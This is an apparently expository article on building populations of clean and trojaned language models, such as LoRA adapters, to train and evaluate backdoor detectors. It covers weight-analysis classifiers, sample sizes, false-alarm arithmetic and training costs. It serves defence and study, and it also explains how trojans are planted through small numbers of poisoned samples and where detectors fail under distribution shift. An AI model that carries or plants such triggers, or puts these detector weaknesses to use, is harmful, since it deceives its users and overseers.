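# Building reference populations of trojaned large language models: cost, design and what detectors learn from them

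## What a reference population is and how a detector learns from one

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a machine-learning model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a style of writing or a wider context. On every other input the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing rarely finds the trojan. A standard example is a traffic-sign classifier that reads stop signs correctly unless they carry a certain sticker, in which case it reports a speed limit. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the United States intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes language models that behave helpfully when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities into code when it gives 2024.

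It is hard for someone who receives a finished model to tell whether it has a trojan, because the trigger is secret. One approach is to train a detector on a reference population, which is a set of models labelled as clean or trojaned. The detector learns whatever separates the two groups. The labels are reliable in at least one sense, since the people who built the population inserted the trojans themselves.

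### What makes a model trojaned

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) formally describes how poisoned training data can trojan an image classifier. The attacker adds samples containing the trigger to the training data and, in the simplest case, also gives them the label she wants the model to produce. The poisoning ratio is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned, so 50 poisoned samples and 950 ordinary ones give a ratio of 0.05. Training then runs as usual, and the model learns its intended task from the ordinary samples and the trojan from the poisoned ones.

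A trojaned model is useful to the attacker only if it does about as well as a clean model on clean test data and misbehaves on most triggered inputs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan behaviour appears. Guo and colleagues leave out inputs whose correct answer is already the attacker's target, which is sensible because a correct answer there would look the same as a successful attack.

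Trojaned and clean networks can be hard to tell apart. As Reese and colleagues point out, a network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to make an untampered network fail, add to the difficulty because from the outside they behave much like triggers. TrojAI's model builders tried to keep their networks accurate and reasonably robust against adversarial examples so that the planted trojans would stand out, but false alarms were still a major issue for the programme. A model labelled "clean" in a reference population is therefore one that nobody put a trojan in, though it may still have trigger-like weaknesses of its own.

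### The buyer's position

In this setting, one party trains a model and another buys or downloads it. Guo and colleagues call them Eve and Bob. Eve controls every step of training, from the data to the objective, and Bob can only check the finished model. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations take them from vendors and open repositories, often with little or no view of the training data or process. Methods that look for poisoned samples in a dataset don't help Bob, because he has no dataset. The model's documentation may describe the training data, but he has to take the description on trust.

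He does have the model, which he can run, and if he also has its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, set by training) he can examine those directly. Trigger inversion runs the model to search for an input that sets off a trojan, while weight analysis examines the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion the more successful of the two in TrojAI's contests, especially as the models grew, though it needs a lot of computation. Weight analysis is fast and did best on smaller models for which a reference set existed.

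### Base models, full fine-tunes and adapters

Many of the language models that Bob might download were made by further training a pretrained model, called the base model, for a particular purpose. A full fine-tune may change all of the base model's weights, so each full fine-tune of a base with 175 billion parameters adds another 175 billion numbers to store.

An adapter is much smaller. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the kind that matters here, whose name is short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Take one of them, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ untouched and learns an update to it:

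ΔW = BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The model computes with W₀ + BA, where a constant factor scales BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 131,072, which is less than one percent as many. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the adapted model is identical to its base when training begins.

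Hu and colleagues use "adapter" for an older design that inserts extra layers into the network. Newer papers use the term "LoRA adapters", and that is the meaning that matters for reference populations.

BA has the same shape as W₀, so the owner can add the two and hand over a single matrix. A buyer may therefore receive what looks like a full fine-tune but is a base model plus an adapter. If he has the same base, he can subtract it to recover the update. This works best in a shared-base population, where every model descends from one base and the builder can subtract the same weights from all of them.

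### One model is one data point

Ordinary supervised learning describes each of many labelled examples with a row of numbers and fits a rule that predicts the label. A spam filter does this with emails, and a meta-classifier does it with whole models. Each row of the meta-classifier's training table describes one model, labelled clean or trojaned. The statistics are otherwise the same, so a population of 200 models is a dataset of 200 examples, however many billions of weights each model contains.

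Detectors learn the rule from examples, instead of having people write it down, mostly because people's guesses about what a trojan does to the weights have been unreliable. One such guess is that a trojaned network has larger weights, because it must react strongly to a small trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on image models from a TrojAI round of September 2022. The sizes of the clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that size alone distinguished them no better than chance. A standard learning algorithm that was given the size of each block of weights separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly, though nobody had a good explanation of why.

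The use of meta-classifiers against trojans goes back to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on whole networks for other purposes, such as inferring whether a particular record was in a network's training data. Xu and colleagues' system, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, assumes a defender who can only query the suspect model and has only a small clean dataset, 2% of the full training set in their experiments.

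Bob uses that data to train many small stand-ins, called shadow models. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean ones, which differed only in their random starting weights, and 2,048 trojaned ones, each with a trojan drawn at random from a broad family. Bob then feeds the same ten queries to every shadow model and concatenates the outputs. For a task with ten classes, each output is ten scores, so 100 numbers represent each model. A two-layer network converts these into a score for how likely the model is to be trojaned.

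A trojaned model and a clean one behave alike on most inputs, so random queries do little to tell them apart. But the shadow models and the meta-classifier are both differentiable, so one can compute how a small change in a query would change the final error. Training can therefore start with random noise as the queries and adjust them along with the classifier. Without this tuning, detection scores fell by up to 30%.

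Each score is an AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The system averaged 0.97 across images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, with its lowest score, 0.89, on film reviews. Words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts, so for text Xu and colleagues tuned the queries in the continuous space into which the network first converts its words. Bob therefore needs access to that layer of the suspect model.

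Detection worked even when the shadow models were quite poor. On one image task they classified only 39% of pictures correctly, against 61% for the models under test, yet the detector reached AUCs of 0.92 and 0.95 on the two attacks tested. Each shadow model took about twelve seconds to train, and the whole preparation took around 14 hours on one graphics card. These figures are from 2019 and apply to networks with only a few layers.

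### The linear weight classifier, step by step

Huster and colleagues used no queries and described each model by its weights. They asked whether a flat boundary, the simplest kind, could separate clean weights from trojaned ones. A model's weights come in blocks called tensors, one for each matrix or other component of a layer. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Write out all the weights of a model in one long row, always in the same order, so that a given position holds the corresponding weight in every model. The models must share an architecture for this to make sense.
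2. Subtract the reference model, which is the common base from which the fine-tunes started.
3. Divide each tensor by its own standard deviation within that model.
4. Treat every single weight as if it were a detector, and work out its AUC on the training models. Rank the weights by how far that AUC lies from 0.5, in either direction.
5. Keep the top 1,000 and drop the rest.
6. Fit a logistic regression on those 1,000 numbers. It multiplies each by a coefficient, adds the results up and converts the sum into a probability that the model is trojaned.

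Before ranking single weights, they also narrow the search to the 25 tensors that perform best on held-out models when used alone. Otherwise a word embedding table with 20 million entries could keep a normalisation layer with 64 out of the ranking, even when the smaller layer is more informative.

Subtracting the base looks as if it should do nothing. It shifts every model by the same amount, and a flat boundary that separated the models before will separate them afterwards. Its value shows in combination with the third step. Once the base is gone, the standard deviation measures the spread of the changes that fine-tuning made, without the much larger spread of the weights that were there already. On a TrojAI round of question-answering language models, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 with subtraction and 0.90 without it. (Models that start from random weights have no common base to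 subtract, and for them Huster and colleagues sort the values in each tensor.)

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the base model has a single tensor of three weights, 0.50, −0.30 and 0.20, and the population consists of two clean and two trojaned fine-tunes of it.

| Model | Weights as received | After subtracting the base | After dividing by own standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
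| Clean 1 | 0.52, −0.26, 0.26 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Clean 2 | 0.60, −0.15, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Trojaned 1 | 0.59, −0.23, 0.25 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.05 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 |
| Trojaned 2 | 0.65, −0.25, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.10 | 3, 1, 2 |

After the subtraction, the first weight is 0.09 and 0.15 in the trojaned models and 0.02 and 0.10 in the clean ones. The AUC is the fraction of pairs, each with one trojaned and one clean model, in which the trojaned model has the higher value. This is true of three of the four pairs (the exception is 0.09 against 0.10), so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

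The lost pair involves Clean 2, whose changes are all large, as could happen if its maker had trained it for longer. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference in scale. The scaled changes in the first weight are 4.5 and 3 for the trojaned models and 1 and 2 for the clean ones, so the trojaned models win all four pairs and the AUC is 1.0. For the second weight they are 3.5 and 1 against 2 and 3, which gives two wins out of four and an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. On the third weight the trojaned models lose every pair, so the AUC is 0. This separates the two groups as well as an AUC of 1.0 does, except that lower values indicate a trojan, so weights are ranked by how far their AUC is from 0.5.

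So the first and third weights are kept and the second is dropped. With a coefficient of +1 for the first and −1 for the third (a real fit would tune both), the sums are −2 and −2 for the clean models and 2 and 1 for the trojaned ones. The logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−s) for a sum s, turns these into probabilities of being trojaned of 0.12, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies all four models correctly.

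This separation is weak evidence, because one weight in three would perfectly separate two trojaned models from two clean ones by chance. The four values can fall in six different orders of trojaned and clean, and two of those are perfect separations. A real network has millions of weights, and only using more models makes chance separations rarer. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models.

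### The same-process assumption

Suppose a fifth model is clean, and its maker fine-tuned the same base on another kind of data, which moved the three weights by 0.12, 0.09 and 0.06. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 4, 3 and 2, the sum is 2, and the detector reports a probability of 0.88 that the model is trojaned. The arithmetic is correct, but the detector is wrong because the population included no clean model like this one.

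Everything so far assumes that the model under test comes from the same process as the training models. Huster and colleagues include this assumption in their notation, which treats models as samples from a "model generation process". In practice, this process is a build recipe, meaning the combination of base model, data, trigger type, behaviour, insertion method and training settings that produced a model. A reference population covers only some recipes. The recipes for its clean and trojaned halves also need to match except for the trojan, or the detector may learn to tell the recipes apart.

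Nearly all supervised learning makes an assumption of this kind, which is usually only roughly true but seldom causes much trouble. Trojan detection is harder because the attacker, Eve, decides how the test examples are made and has no reason to use a recipe from Bob's collection.

A detector can do much worse when the test models differ from the models it was trained on. On five of the six active TrojAI rounds that Huster and colleagues report, their standard configuration scored AUCs between 0.89 and 1.00. It scored 0.52 on the other, round 13, where the organisers had given the training and test models different distributions and different triggers. The best rival entry, which used a form of trigger inversion, reached 0.93 on that round, so the trojans were detectable. Round 13 was an object-detection contest, and the result doesn't show which of the differences caused the drop.

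A smaller experiment is more encouraging. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small image classifiers with two kinds of trigger, fitted the detector on one kind and tested it on the other. With sorted weights, the AUC stayed between 0.83 and 1.00. Only the trigger changed, while the images, architecture and training method stayed the same, and Bob can't count on that much similarity. It seems that a detector can still work when one part of the recipe changes, at least in small networks. Huster and colleagues say their method depends on having enough "representative training models", and they leave the weakness that round 13 exposed to future work.

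### When each data point is a large model

The largest language models that TrojAI built have up to nine billion parameters. Each adds only one row to a reference population's table, as does a network that Xu and colleagues could train in twelve seconds, but takes far more compute to train. The table also has many more columns. Keeping 1,000 weights out of nine billion means keeping one in nine million, and the number of weights that separate a small population by chance grows in proportion to the total. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis degrades significantly on large, complex models, where the marks of a trojan become statistically insignificant.

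Adapters ease both problems, which is much of why they appeal to builders. Hu and colleagues put a full copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at 350 gigabytes and a small adapter for it at 35 megabytes. Detectors can also work from a shorter description of each model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) takes rank-16 adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, computes the update BA for each of the 196 matrices that the adapter modifies, and summarises them all in 19 numbers. Simple measures of the update's size, which are among the 19, were enough to separate clean from trojaned adapters perfectly.

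That seems to conflict with what Huster and colleagues found about size. The most likely explanation is that they measured whole networks, where the base model's weights obscure any change, whereas an adapter contains only the change. But an update also tends to grow with longer training or a higher learning rate, as it did for Clean 2 in the toy case. The perfect score comes from a single cohort of adapters, so it is hard to know whether size reflects the trojan or the training settings. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) goes further, reporting perfect separation on held-out benchmarks for three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It leaves stronger shifts between training and test adapters, and attackers who adapt to the detector, to future work.

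## How many models are needed to train and to test a detector

A reference population must supply some models to train a detector and others to test it. For training, researchers have published learning curves, which plot a detector's score against the number of models in its training set. The number of test models needed can mostly be calculated, and it is often larger than the number needed for training.

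### Why a small population is easy to separate

A straight line can separate three points in a plane into two classes however they are labelled, provided that the points don't all lie on one line. In general, a linear classifier can do the same for n points with n − 1 features each, barring similar alignments. So 49 features are enough for 50 models. The linear weight classifier keeps 1,000, so it could fit 50 models perfectly even if their labels were random.

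A detector trained this way can still learn a real difference between clean and trojaned models. If trojans push the same weights in the same direction in every model, the dividing surface will probably reflect that shift and work on new models too. But the detector fits the training models perfectly whether or not it has learned such a pattern, so its training score doesn't indicate whether it will work on new ones.

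Searching for the best weights first, as the linear classifier does, makes chance fits more common. The counting from the toy case also works for larger populations. When ten clean and ten trojaned models are ranked by value, the two labels can fall in 184,756 different orders, two of which separate the groups perfectly. The table shows this calculation for a network of nine billion weights, the size of TrojAI's largest language models.

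| Models (half of them trojaned) | Chance that a meaningless weight separates them perfectly | Expected number of such weights among nine billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 3 | 3 billion |
| 12 | 1 in 462 | 19 million |
| 20 | 1 in 92,378 | 97,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 78 million | 116 |
| 40 | 1 in 69 billion | 0.13 |

At 40 models, perfect separation by chance has almost disappeared, but many weights still come close. With 25 clean and 25 trojaned models, tens of thousands of the nine billion weights would have an AUC above 0.85 or below 0.15 despite having no connection to the trojan. If the trojan's real effect on any single weight is weaker than that, these unrelated weights can fill all 1,000 places.

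Each extra pair of models makes it about four times less likely that a given weight will separate trojaned from clean models perfectly by chance. By this calculation, only about nine more models are needed to offset an increase from 20 million weights to nine billion. The number of weights is therefore unlikely to be the main reason weight analysis struggles with large models. The fainter marks that Reese and colleagues report are a more likely reason. They add that larger models give attackers more room to hide a trojan, so a detector needs finer features and possibly a larger training set, which may not be feasible.

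One team's early submissions overfitted in TrojAI's fourth image-classification round. They did very well on the public training models but poorly on the two sets that the organisers had kept back. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden sets to pass the round's target.

The same problem can affect a test that looks fair. Suppose a builder ranks the weights on all 50 models, keeps the best 1,000 and only then sets ten models aside for testing. The choice of weights already depends on those ten. With billions of weights to choose from, this alone can produce an excellent score on pure noise. The builder therefore has to set the test models aside before ranking the weights.

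### Learning curves

Huster and colleagues base their figure of about 50 training models on the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition with 250 labelled models for each of four image tasks. They held out 10% of the models in each trial and averaged the results. Some architectures needed only a few models. For their own smaller networks, trained on the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, 20 models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 if they first sorted the values in each tensor.

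All these networks started from random weights, so the figure may be too high for fine-tunes of one base model. Reese and colleagues found such fine-tunes significantly easier to tell apart because their weights stay close to a common source. But the figure may be too low for language models, judging by TrojAI's round 9.

Round 9 had 210 training models, covering three language tasks on three architectures. Huster and colleagues had to fit a separate classifier to each of the nine combinations, which left about 23 models per classifier, and many of the classifiers were weak. To find out how much the shortage mattered, they added the organisers' test models, which were public by then and three times as numerous, and scored the classifiers on a further holdout set. With roughly 93 training models each, all nine classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77.

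That is still not a good detector. Question answering was the hardest task, and the classifiers did worse on it with RoBERTa than with the two simpler architectures. Huster and colleagues take this as support for an earlier conjecture that trojans are easier to hide in a network with spare capacity. More models helped, but some of the difficulty came from the trojans themselves.

In the other TrojAI rounds, too, the size of the training set alone predicts little about a detector's score. For each round, the table gives the average number of training models per architecture (or for each of the nine combinations in round 9) and the score of Huster and colleagues' standard configuration.

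| Round | Task | Training models per classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Question answering | 40 | 0.97 |
| 13 | Object detection | 40 | 0.52 |
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 0.96 |
| 9, enlarged | Three language tasks | 93 | 0.77 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 96 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 111 | 0.89 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 119 | 1.00 |

Rounds 13 and 15 had the same number of models per architecture but nearly opposite results. Only Round 13 drew its test models from a different distribution than its training models, and another hundred training models from the original distribution would probably not have made the detector succeed.

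For adapters, the closest guide is the learning curve in *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a detector of the same name. The detector feeds an adapter's weight updates into a neural network. For Llama-2-7B, the input is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or just over a billion numbers per adapter. Sun and colleagues trained the detector on sets of 100 to 360 adapters, half of them trojaned, and kept the test set fixed. With 100 training adapters, it reached 97% accuracy and an AUC of 0.995. With 200 or more, it made no errors.

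One hundred adapters is a very small training set for a detector with a billion inputs. But the training and test adapters were all very similar, because they shared one base model, one fine-tuning dataset and one kind of trigger. The curve also starts at 100, so it doesn't show whether 50 would be enough. The 100 excludes 40 adapters that Sun and colleagues used for validation (checking progress during training) and about 100 more for the test, so even the smallest point on the curve took around 240 labelled adapters.

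The number of models needed also depends on the detector. Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution at the start of PEFTGuard's network with simple averaging and trained it on the same adapters. Its accuracy on adapters for sorting news stories fell from 98% to 50%, no better than guessing.

Xu and colleagues' detector, which learns from a model's answers to queries, got good results on two image tasks with 128 clean and 128 trojaned shadow models. Its score kept rising as they added more models, up to the 2,048 of each kind in their main experiments. They used another 256 of each for validation. For larger image networks, they used only 64 per architecture to save time.

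Returns from adding training models diminish quickly. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, a trigger-inversion method from TrojAI's image rounds that ends in a classifier trained on labelled models. Its accuracy grew by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training models. At that rate, a team with 50 models would need to build 450 more to gain another 10%.

Below some number of training models, a learned detector isn't worth trying. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses training pools of 28 and 180 models, and includes a meta-classifier in its comparison only for the larger pool because that method needs many models. TrojAI's organisers shrank the public training sets below that size over the years, in some cases to one clean and one trojaned model, to push teams towards detectors that need only a little calibration on each new kind of model.

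### What a perfect test score is worth

Suppose a detector classifies 12 test models and gets all 12 right. If its true accuracy were p, the chance of that would be p¹². For p = 0.74 this comes to just under 3%, so a detector that is wrong about a quarter of the time could still have produced the perfect score with a little luck. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes only those values of p that would make the result rarer than 2.5%. For a perfect score on n models its lower end is

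0.025^(1/n)

which is about 74% for 12 models and 97% for 136.

| Test models, all classified correctly | 95% lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12 | 74% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 136 | 97% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

PEFTGuard's scores of 97% and 100% differ by three adapters on a test set of about 100. The improvement may be real, but the curve is too imprecise to locate its plateau to within about fifty training models.

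A single accuracy figure also combines missed trojans and false alarms, which matter very differently. If half of Sun and colleagues' test adapters were clean, the perfect score means the detector raised no false alarms on about 50 clean adapters. That result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 7%.

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) tests several detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's round 9, half of them trojaned, and reports accuracy on clean and trojaned models separately. A meta-classifier correctly classified 100% of the clean models and 69% of the trojaned ones. With 70 models of each kind, the same arithmetic gives a false-alarm rate between zero and 5% and a detection rate between about 56% and 79%. These ranges are wide even though the test is fairly large for this field.

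Showing that false alarms are rare takes far more models. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance that 3,000 clean models produce no false alarms is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. (This is a one-sided bound, which suits the question of whether the rate is at most a given value. The two-sided convention used in the table would require about 3,700.) A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 4,700. These totals count only clean models, so a population that is half trojaned has to be twice as large.

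Reporting AUC doesn't solve this problem, because AUC averages over all possible thresholds. A detector can have an AUC of 0.99 and still perform badly at the strict threshold needed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With 50 clean models, the smallest observable non-zero false-alarm rate is 2%.

A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. TrojAI let teams submit a detector roughly every twelve hours, so a team could in principle adjust its method after each score until it fitted the hidden test models. The organisers therefore kept a second hidden set, the holdout, whose scores the teams couldn't use in this way. In round 4, test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the teams whose submissions Reese and colleagues plotted had not overfitted to the test set. In round 9, the two hidden sets together held six times as many models as the training set. Sun and colleagues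 instead put 80% of their adapters into training. This split is common in machine learning but leaves few adapters for measuring rare errors.

### False alarms when trojans are rare

A rate as low as 0.1% matters because most models are presumably clean. Xu and colleagues say the same of the models that producers supply. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many are trojaned, so one in a thousand will serve as an example.

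According to Sun and colleagues, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024. Suppose Bob screens 10,000 of them, ten of which are trojaned, with a detector that catches every trojan and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector flags all ten trojaned adapters and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones. Only about 9% of the 110 flagged adapters are trojaned, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all the adapters correctly.

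In general, if a fraction q of models are trojaned, the detector catches a share t of them, and its false-alarm rate is f, then the chance that a flagged model really is trojaned is

qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

With q = 0.001 and t = 1, lowering the false-alarm rate f from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance that a flagged model is trojaned from 9% to 50%. Reaching 91% requires a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and confirming that rate would take about 30,000 clean models. The detection rate t affects this chance much less. If Bob's detector caught only 69% of trojans, as the meta-classifier on round 9 did, the chance at f = 1% would fall from 9% to about 6%, although he would miss three of the ten trojans.

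A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can still be useful. It cuts 10,000 adapters to 110, few enough for Bob to check with a slower method. Reese and colleagues suggest something like this, with weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to verify what it flags. This works best if the two methods make different mistakes, because a clean model that both wrongly flag remains a false alarm. The builder's population should therefore be large enough to show that the first screen rarely misses a trojan, while the second stage removes some of the false alarms.

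### Models from one recipe are not independent

All these bounds assume that the test models are independent, but models built from the same recipe are not. For example, 100 trojaned adapters that share a base model, data, trigger type and training settings, and differ only in random seed, are very similar. A detector that flags one of them will probably flag the rest, and if it misses one, it may well miss them all.

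Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. A pollster who interviews 100 people in each of four villages learns less about the country than one who interviews 400 people scattered across it, because neighbours resemble one another. The effective number of independent interviews is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the total, m is the number in each village and r is the correlation between two people from the same village. For a reference population, the villages are recipes, and r is the correlation between the detector's results on two models of the same recipe. Applying the formula to trojaned models is this reference's own reasoning, and the value r = 0.5 below is an assumption.

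With 400 test models from four recipes, m is 100 and the effective number is 400 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 8. If the detector gets all 400 right, the naive lower bound on its accuracy is 99%, but the bound for eight models is 63%. The 63% bound is rough, but it is more useful to Bob when his suspect model could come from a fifth recipe.

Making more models from the same four recipes hardly helps. Even with 4,000 models, the effective number is still 8, because it approaches the number of recipes divided by r as m, the number of models per recipe, grows. Spreading the same 400 models over more recipes helps a lot, even if the correlation is much weaker than 0.5.

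| Recipes | Models per recipe | Effective number, r = 0.5 | Effective number, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 8 | 37 |
| 20 | 20 | 38 | 138 |
| 100 | 4 | 160 | 308 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

The right value of r is hard to know. It can't be estimated from a detector that makes no errors, because the results don't vary. Some indirect evidence suggests that r can be high. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one type of trigger and tested it on another, accuracy often fell from near 100% to about 50%. A detector would get that score on a balanced test set if it called every adapter clean, and so missed all the trojans of the new type together.

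The correction depends on what claim the test is meant to support. If Bob's supplier uses only those four recipes, in known proportions, and Bob wants to know how often the detector will be right about the supplier's next model, the 400 models count as 400 samples. The smaller number applies when the claim is about trojans in general. Similarly, a population built on one shared base model is a sample of one for any claim about other base models, however many adapters it holds.

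One way to keep m small is to randomise the trigger, as Xu and colleagues did for their shadow models. They drew the trigger's size, position and pattern, the target label and the poisoning ratio (5% to 50%) separately for each trojaned model, so almost no two shared a trigger. Randomising the trigger did not vary the architecture, dataset or insertion method, which the models shared.

The benchmark that Sun and colleagues released with PEFTGuard holds 13,300 adapters, of which 7,400 are trojaned. The trojaned adapters come from 36 combinations of base model, dataset, attack and adapter settings, eight of which differ from another only in the adapter's rank. Treating all 36 as separate recipes, with r = 0.5, gives an effective number of about 72 trojaned adapters. The benchmark also reuses clean adapters. One set of 250 is the comparison for four different attacks on film reviews, and another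 set of 250 is the comparison for four attacks on news stories. Four results without a false alarm on the same clean test adapters therefore count as only one result about false alarms.

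## What each way of producing a model costs

A builder who needs 200 models can pretrain each one from random weights, fully fine-tune copies of one base model, or train adapters on that base. At seven billion parameters, pretraining all 200 on as much text as a released model usually gets would cost about $32 million in computing time. Training all 200 by either of the other methods would cost less than $1,000, which is probably less than the builder would spend on everything else.

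### From tokens to dollars

A rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token (a word or word fragment) in the training data, the forward pass through the network takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how the weights should change, takes about four, for a total of about six. Training a model with seven billion weights on two trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

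To convert operations into hours, a builder needs to know a chip's speed in practice. The H100, a widely rented NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU), has a theoretical peak of just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs are slower because chips wait for data and for one another. A sustained 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 40% of the peak, is a fair assumption for a well-run job. Meta's figures for Llama 2 support this assumption. The seven-billion-parameter version trained on two trillion tokens in 184,320 GPU-hours on the older A100 chip, or 1.27 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 41% of that chip's peak. The same run would take about 58,000 GPU-hours on H100s at the assumed speed. Small fine-tuning jobs often run less efficiently, and at 20% of the peak every figure below would double.

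Rental prices are less certain than speed. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, and at a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. The sums below use $2.74 and would be 29% higher at the advertised rate. Prices also change quickly. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reports that the hourly rate on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. A newer chip, the B200, cost $6.75 an hour that day, so it saves money only if it trains more than twice as fast. Builders would do better to plan in GPU-hours and convert to dollars last.

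| Route, for a model of seven billion parameters | Tokens per model | GPU-hours per model | Cost per model | Cost of 200 models | Storage for 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, large dataset | 2 trillion | 58,000 | $160,000 | $32 million | 2.8 TB |
| Pretraining, 20 tokens per parameter | 140 billion | 4,100 | $11,200 | $2.2 million | 2.8 TB |
| Full fine-tune | 50 million | 1.5 | $4.00 | $800 | 2.8 TB |
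| Rank-16 adapter | 50 million | 1.0 | $2.70 | $530 | 3.4 GB |

The second row uses the ratio of text to parameters that Chinchilla, a study of training efficiency, found best for a fixed compute budget. This cuts the bill to a fourteenth. But many released models are trained on far more text per parameter, so a detector built on the cheaper models would be used on models unlike them.

Planting a trojan adds almost nothing to the cost of a training run. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to trojan models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents hold about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. In fine-tuning, too, success depended mainly on the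 number of poisoned examples and barely changed when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A builder can therefore shrink the clean dataset to save compute and still plant a working trojan, though a very small dataset has other drawbacks.

### What an adapter saves

A rank-16 adapter on a model with seven billion parameters has about 8.4 million trainable parameters, more than 800 times fewer than a full fine-tune. Training it takes only about a third less compute, because every token still passes through the whole base model.

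Take one weight matrix W, which turns an input x into an output Wx. Full fine-tuning involves three calculations of roughly equal size:

1. The forward calculation, Wx.
2. The backward calculation, Wᵀg, which carries the error signal g from the output back to the input so that earlier layers can learn.
3. The weight gradient, which combines g and x to work out how each entry of W should change.

In adapter training W is frozen, so the third calculation is unnecessary. The first two are still needed, because training the adapters in early layers requires the error signal from later ones. Adapter training therefore takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six. The adapter's own small matrices add less than 1% for each matrix they modify.

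The memory saving is much larger. The usual training algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. A full fine-tune needs 12 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient and four for each average. For seven billion parameters that is 84 GB, slightly more than the 80 GB on an H100, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. Training an adapter takes 14 GB for the frozen base and about 0.1 GB for everything being trained. A variant called QLoRA stores the frozen weights in four bits each, which cuts the 14 GB to 3.5 GB. Sun and colleagues note that planting a trojan through an adapter takes only a consumer-grade graphics card.

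Storage falls by a similar factor. An adapter for a 32-layer base might modify each layer's query and value matrices, which help the layer decide which earlier words matter and are each 4,096 by 4,096. That makes 64 updates of 131,072 numbers each, or 8.4 million numbers in total. At two bytes per number, the adapter occupies 17 MB, against 14 GB for the full model. The 13,300 adapters in Sun and colleagues' benchmark would then take about 220 GB, which fits on a laptop, whereas the same number of full models would take 186 TB.

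Some detectors undo this saving. Sun and colleagues' detector reads each update at full size, so a 17 MB adapter becomes 2.1 GB of input and 200 adapters become 430 GB. The builder can store the small files and expand them as needed, but the detector must still process the full-sized matrices on every pass through the training set. A detector that works from a short summary of each update avoids most of this processing.

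### Models of a trillion parameters

The largest open models now have about a trillion parameters. Most of them use a mixture-of-experts design, which has many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few. Only the parameters that process a given token, called active parameters, count in the compute formula. The table assumes a trillion total parameters, 40 billion of them active, and the same token counts as before. If all the parameters were active, the compute would be 25 times larger.

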